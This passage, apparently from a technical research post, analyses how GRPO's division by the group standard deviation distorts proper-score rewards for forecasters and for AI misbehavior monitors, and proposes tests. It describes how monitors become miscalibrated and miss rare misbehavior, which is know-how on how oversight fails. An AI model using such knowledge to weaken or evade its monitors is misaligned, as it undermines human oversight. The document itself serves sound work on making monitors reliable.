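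Ye and colleagues found that, in practice, their forecasting agent's reports became too extreme. They trained the agent from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, and kept everything else the same. The table gives the results on 3,188 forecasts. Brier penalties run from 0 to 2, and unreadable forecasts receive the worst possible score.

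| Reward | Division | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score | Unreadable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division worsened both scores, including the one that wasn't used as the reward. The model's Brier penalty before training was 0.731 in the paper's main evaluation, so training with the division seems to have been worse than no training.

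Ye and colleagues also compared each pair of models using only cases where both gave a readable forecast. Scores were still significantly better without the division, so unreadable forecasts don't explain the difference. Most of the damage was to calibration, since the models did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was right.

The formula assumes that every output in a group rests on the same evidence. When a model searches for its own evidence, or a monitor decides which log files to open, outputs in the same group can rest on different evidence, so the formula is only a guide to what happens in full training.

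### What the division does to a composite reward

The formula covers a proper score alone, but we can extend it to a composite reward, λS + T. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that GRPO divides the summed reward by its total standard deviation:

σ² = λ²Var(S) + Var(T) + 2λCov(S,T).

Here the variances and the covariance are computed within one group. Dividing by σ leaves the balance between S and T unchanged within a group, but the effective weight on the score becomes λ/σ. Anything that makes T vary more usually lowers this weight. In one of their three-reward examples, a single large-scale reward accounts for 91% of σ².

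Suppose T is an explanation grade unrelated to q. Without the division, such a term doesn't change the best report. The next table again uses the monitor with a belief of 0.2 and reports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with λ = 1. It assumes the grade varies independently of the reports and uses the formula for large groups.

| Standard deviation of the grades | Weight on the score if misbehavior | Weight on the score if innocent | Target |
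|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.195 |

Two cases that deserve the same report can therefore affect training very differently. If all the explanations for an innocent case get the same grade, the score counts about 15 times as much as when the grades vary by 0.5. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, similarly describe the division as determining where learning happens and how strongly.

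Varied grades also bring the target closer to the honest 0.2, because they make the total standard deviation similar under both outcomes. Raising λ undoes this. When grades vary by 0.5, increasing λ from 1 to 10 moves the target from 0.195 to 0.10. Although a larger λ protects the report from added terms when there is no division, it can bring back the distortion once the division is applied. With the division and no added terms, changing λ has no effect.

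A grade that varies under only one outcome creates a separate distortion. Without the division, a developer can safely grade explanations only on cases that turn out to be misbehavior. With the division, this can shift the target. For example, a monitor might believe the probability of misbehavior is 0.5 and report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Its Brier rewards vary equally under both outcomes, so the score alone has an honest target of 0.5, even with the division. Adding grades that vary by 0.1 on misbehavior lowers the target to 0.39.

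Format errors change the weight even more abruptly. Suppose a group on an innocent case contains four reports of 0.05 and four of 0.15. After the division, the advantage of the 0.05 reports is 2.0 higher than that of the 0.15 reports. If one of the 0.15 reports is instead unreadable and gets −1, the gap between the remaining reports falls to 0.06, so a single bad output weakens the training signal about the probability by a factor of 33. As the monitor learns the format, the proper score gains influence even if λ stays the same.

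Results with another kind of reward suggest that such effects occur in training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a bonus for diverse answers and calculated that the division changes the mix of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

### Dividing each reward separately

Developers who combine several rewards have another reason to adjust the rewards' scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when it added two rewards before dividing by the standard deviation, one dominated training by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. It therefore used the method from *GDPO* (2026), which divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them.

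That prevents an explanation grade from changing the weight on the score, but it doesn't restore the incentive to report honestly, because the program still divides the proper score by a number that depends on the outcome. In the example above, the target would be 0.06 however much the grades vary. A developer who rewards the probability separately can have the same problem. Masks can keep the explanation's grade from affecting the tokens that state q, but the program still distorts q's own reward if it divides that reward by its standard deviation within the group.

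*CorrGRPO* comes closer to solving the problem. It divides by a number based on the correlations between rewards instead of the sizes of the rewards. With a single reward, this number is always 1, so a proper score stays proper.

With an added term, the number the method divides by can still depend on the outcome. Suppose the grader gives higher grades to explanations that accompany higher reports. The grade and the score then rise together on misbehavior and move in opposite directions on innocent cases. If the correlations are 0.5 and −0.5, the method divides by 1.73 on misbehavior and by 1 on innocent cases, so a monitor that believes the probability of misbehavior is 0.2 is trained to report 0.13. Hu and colleagues tested the method on coding, tool use and agent security and report better results than with GRPO, but they did not train models to state probabilities.

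### Training without the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract only the group's average. Ye and colleagues prove that this keeps the average update pointing in the direction that the proper score favors. The update shrinks, by one eighth in a group of eight, because each output's own reward is part of the average. RLOO avoids this shrinkage by leaving the output's own reward out of the average. PPO also works, as the earlier table showed, but the developer has to train a second model.

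Developers divide by the standard deviation to keep updates a similar size from case to case, so removing the division could hurt training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with a learned reward model and made little difference on math problems with clear right answers. A monitor's proper score probably belongs with the noisy rewards, because a single label gives little evidence about whether the right probability was 0.02 or 0.05, and reports on ordinary cases will often be close together.

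A developer who still wants to control the size of updates could divide by a single standard deviation computed across a whole batch of cases. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that this is usual in reinforcement learning, and criticizes GRPO's version for giving extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. In a large batch, one case's outcome hardly changes the divisor, so the distortion should be small. But the batch needs enough misbehavior cases, because a few large penalties could otherwise determine the divisor.

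Training can also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. When Turtel and colleagues compared five proper rules, they left out the division and also the KL penalty, because the penalty trades forecast quality against closeness to the original model. A small penalty may do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec kept one in the CRISPR experiment, and the three methods without the division still had calibration errors of 0.04 or less.

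Removing the division doesn't guarantee good calibration. The untrained model in Turtel and colleagues' comparison had a calibration error of 0.110. Training lowered it to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, but only to 0.095 with a proper rule that puts most of its weight on thresholds near one half. That rule would be a poor choice for a monitor of rare misbehavior with any training algorithm.

### The missing test on monitors

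None of these experiments trained a monitor, and none involved an outcome as rare as misbehavior might be. Strong effects are naturally rare in the CRISPR data, but Bereket and Leskovec chose equal numbers of positive and negative cases for simplicity. In Ye and colleagues' test set, the average question had about eight possible outcomes.

If a monitor's base rate is 2%, its belief will be below one half on nearly every case. The calculation for closely spaced reports predicts that GRPO with the division will push nearly all of its reports toward 0. An alarm set at 0.02 would then fail to go off on many cases that should trigger it, such as those with a belief of 0.1 or 0.3. The push may weaken before reports get that low, because a group provides no training signal once all its reports are the same.

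Tests of yes-or-no verdicts could easily miss this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, measures how often monitors miss misbehavior and how often they flag innocent cases. If a monitor flags only cases where it reports a probability of at least one half, reports of 0.3 and 0.01 produce the same verdict, so neither measure would change.

A direct test would be to train the same monitor twice on the same cases at a realistic base rate, once with the division and once without. The low reported probabilities would then need to be compared with how often misbehavior occurred, using bins narrow enough to separate 0.01 from 0.05. Repeating both runs with an explanation grade would show whether the added term changes the weight on the score as much as the calculation suggests.
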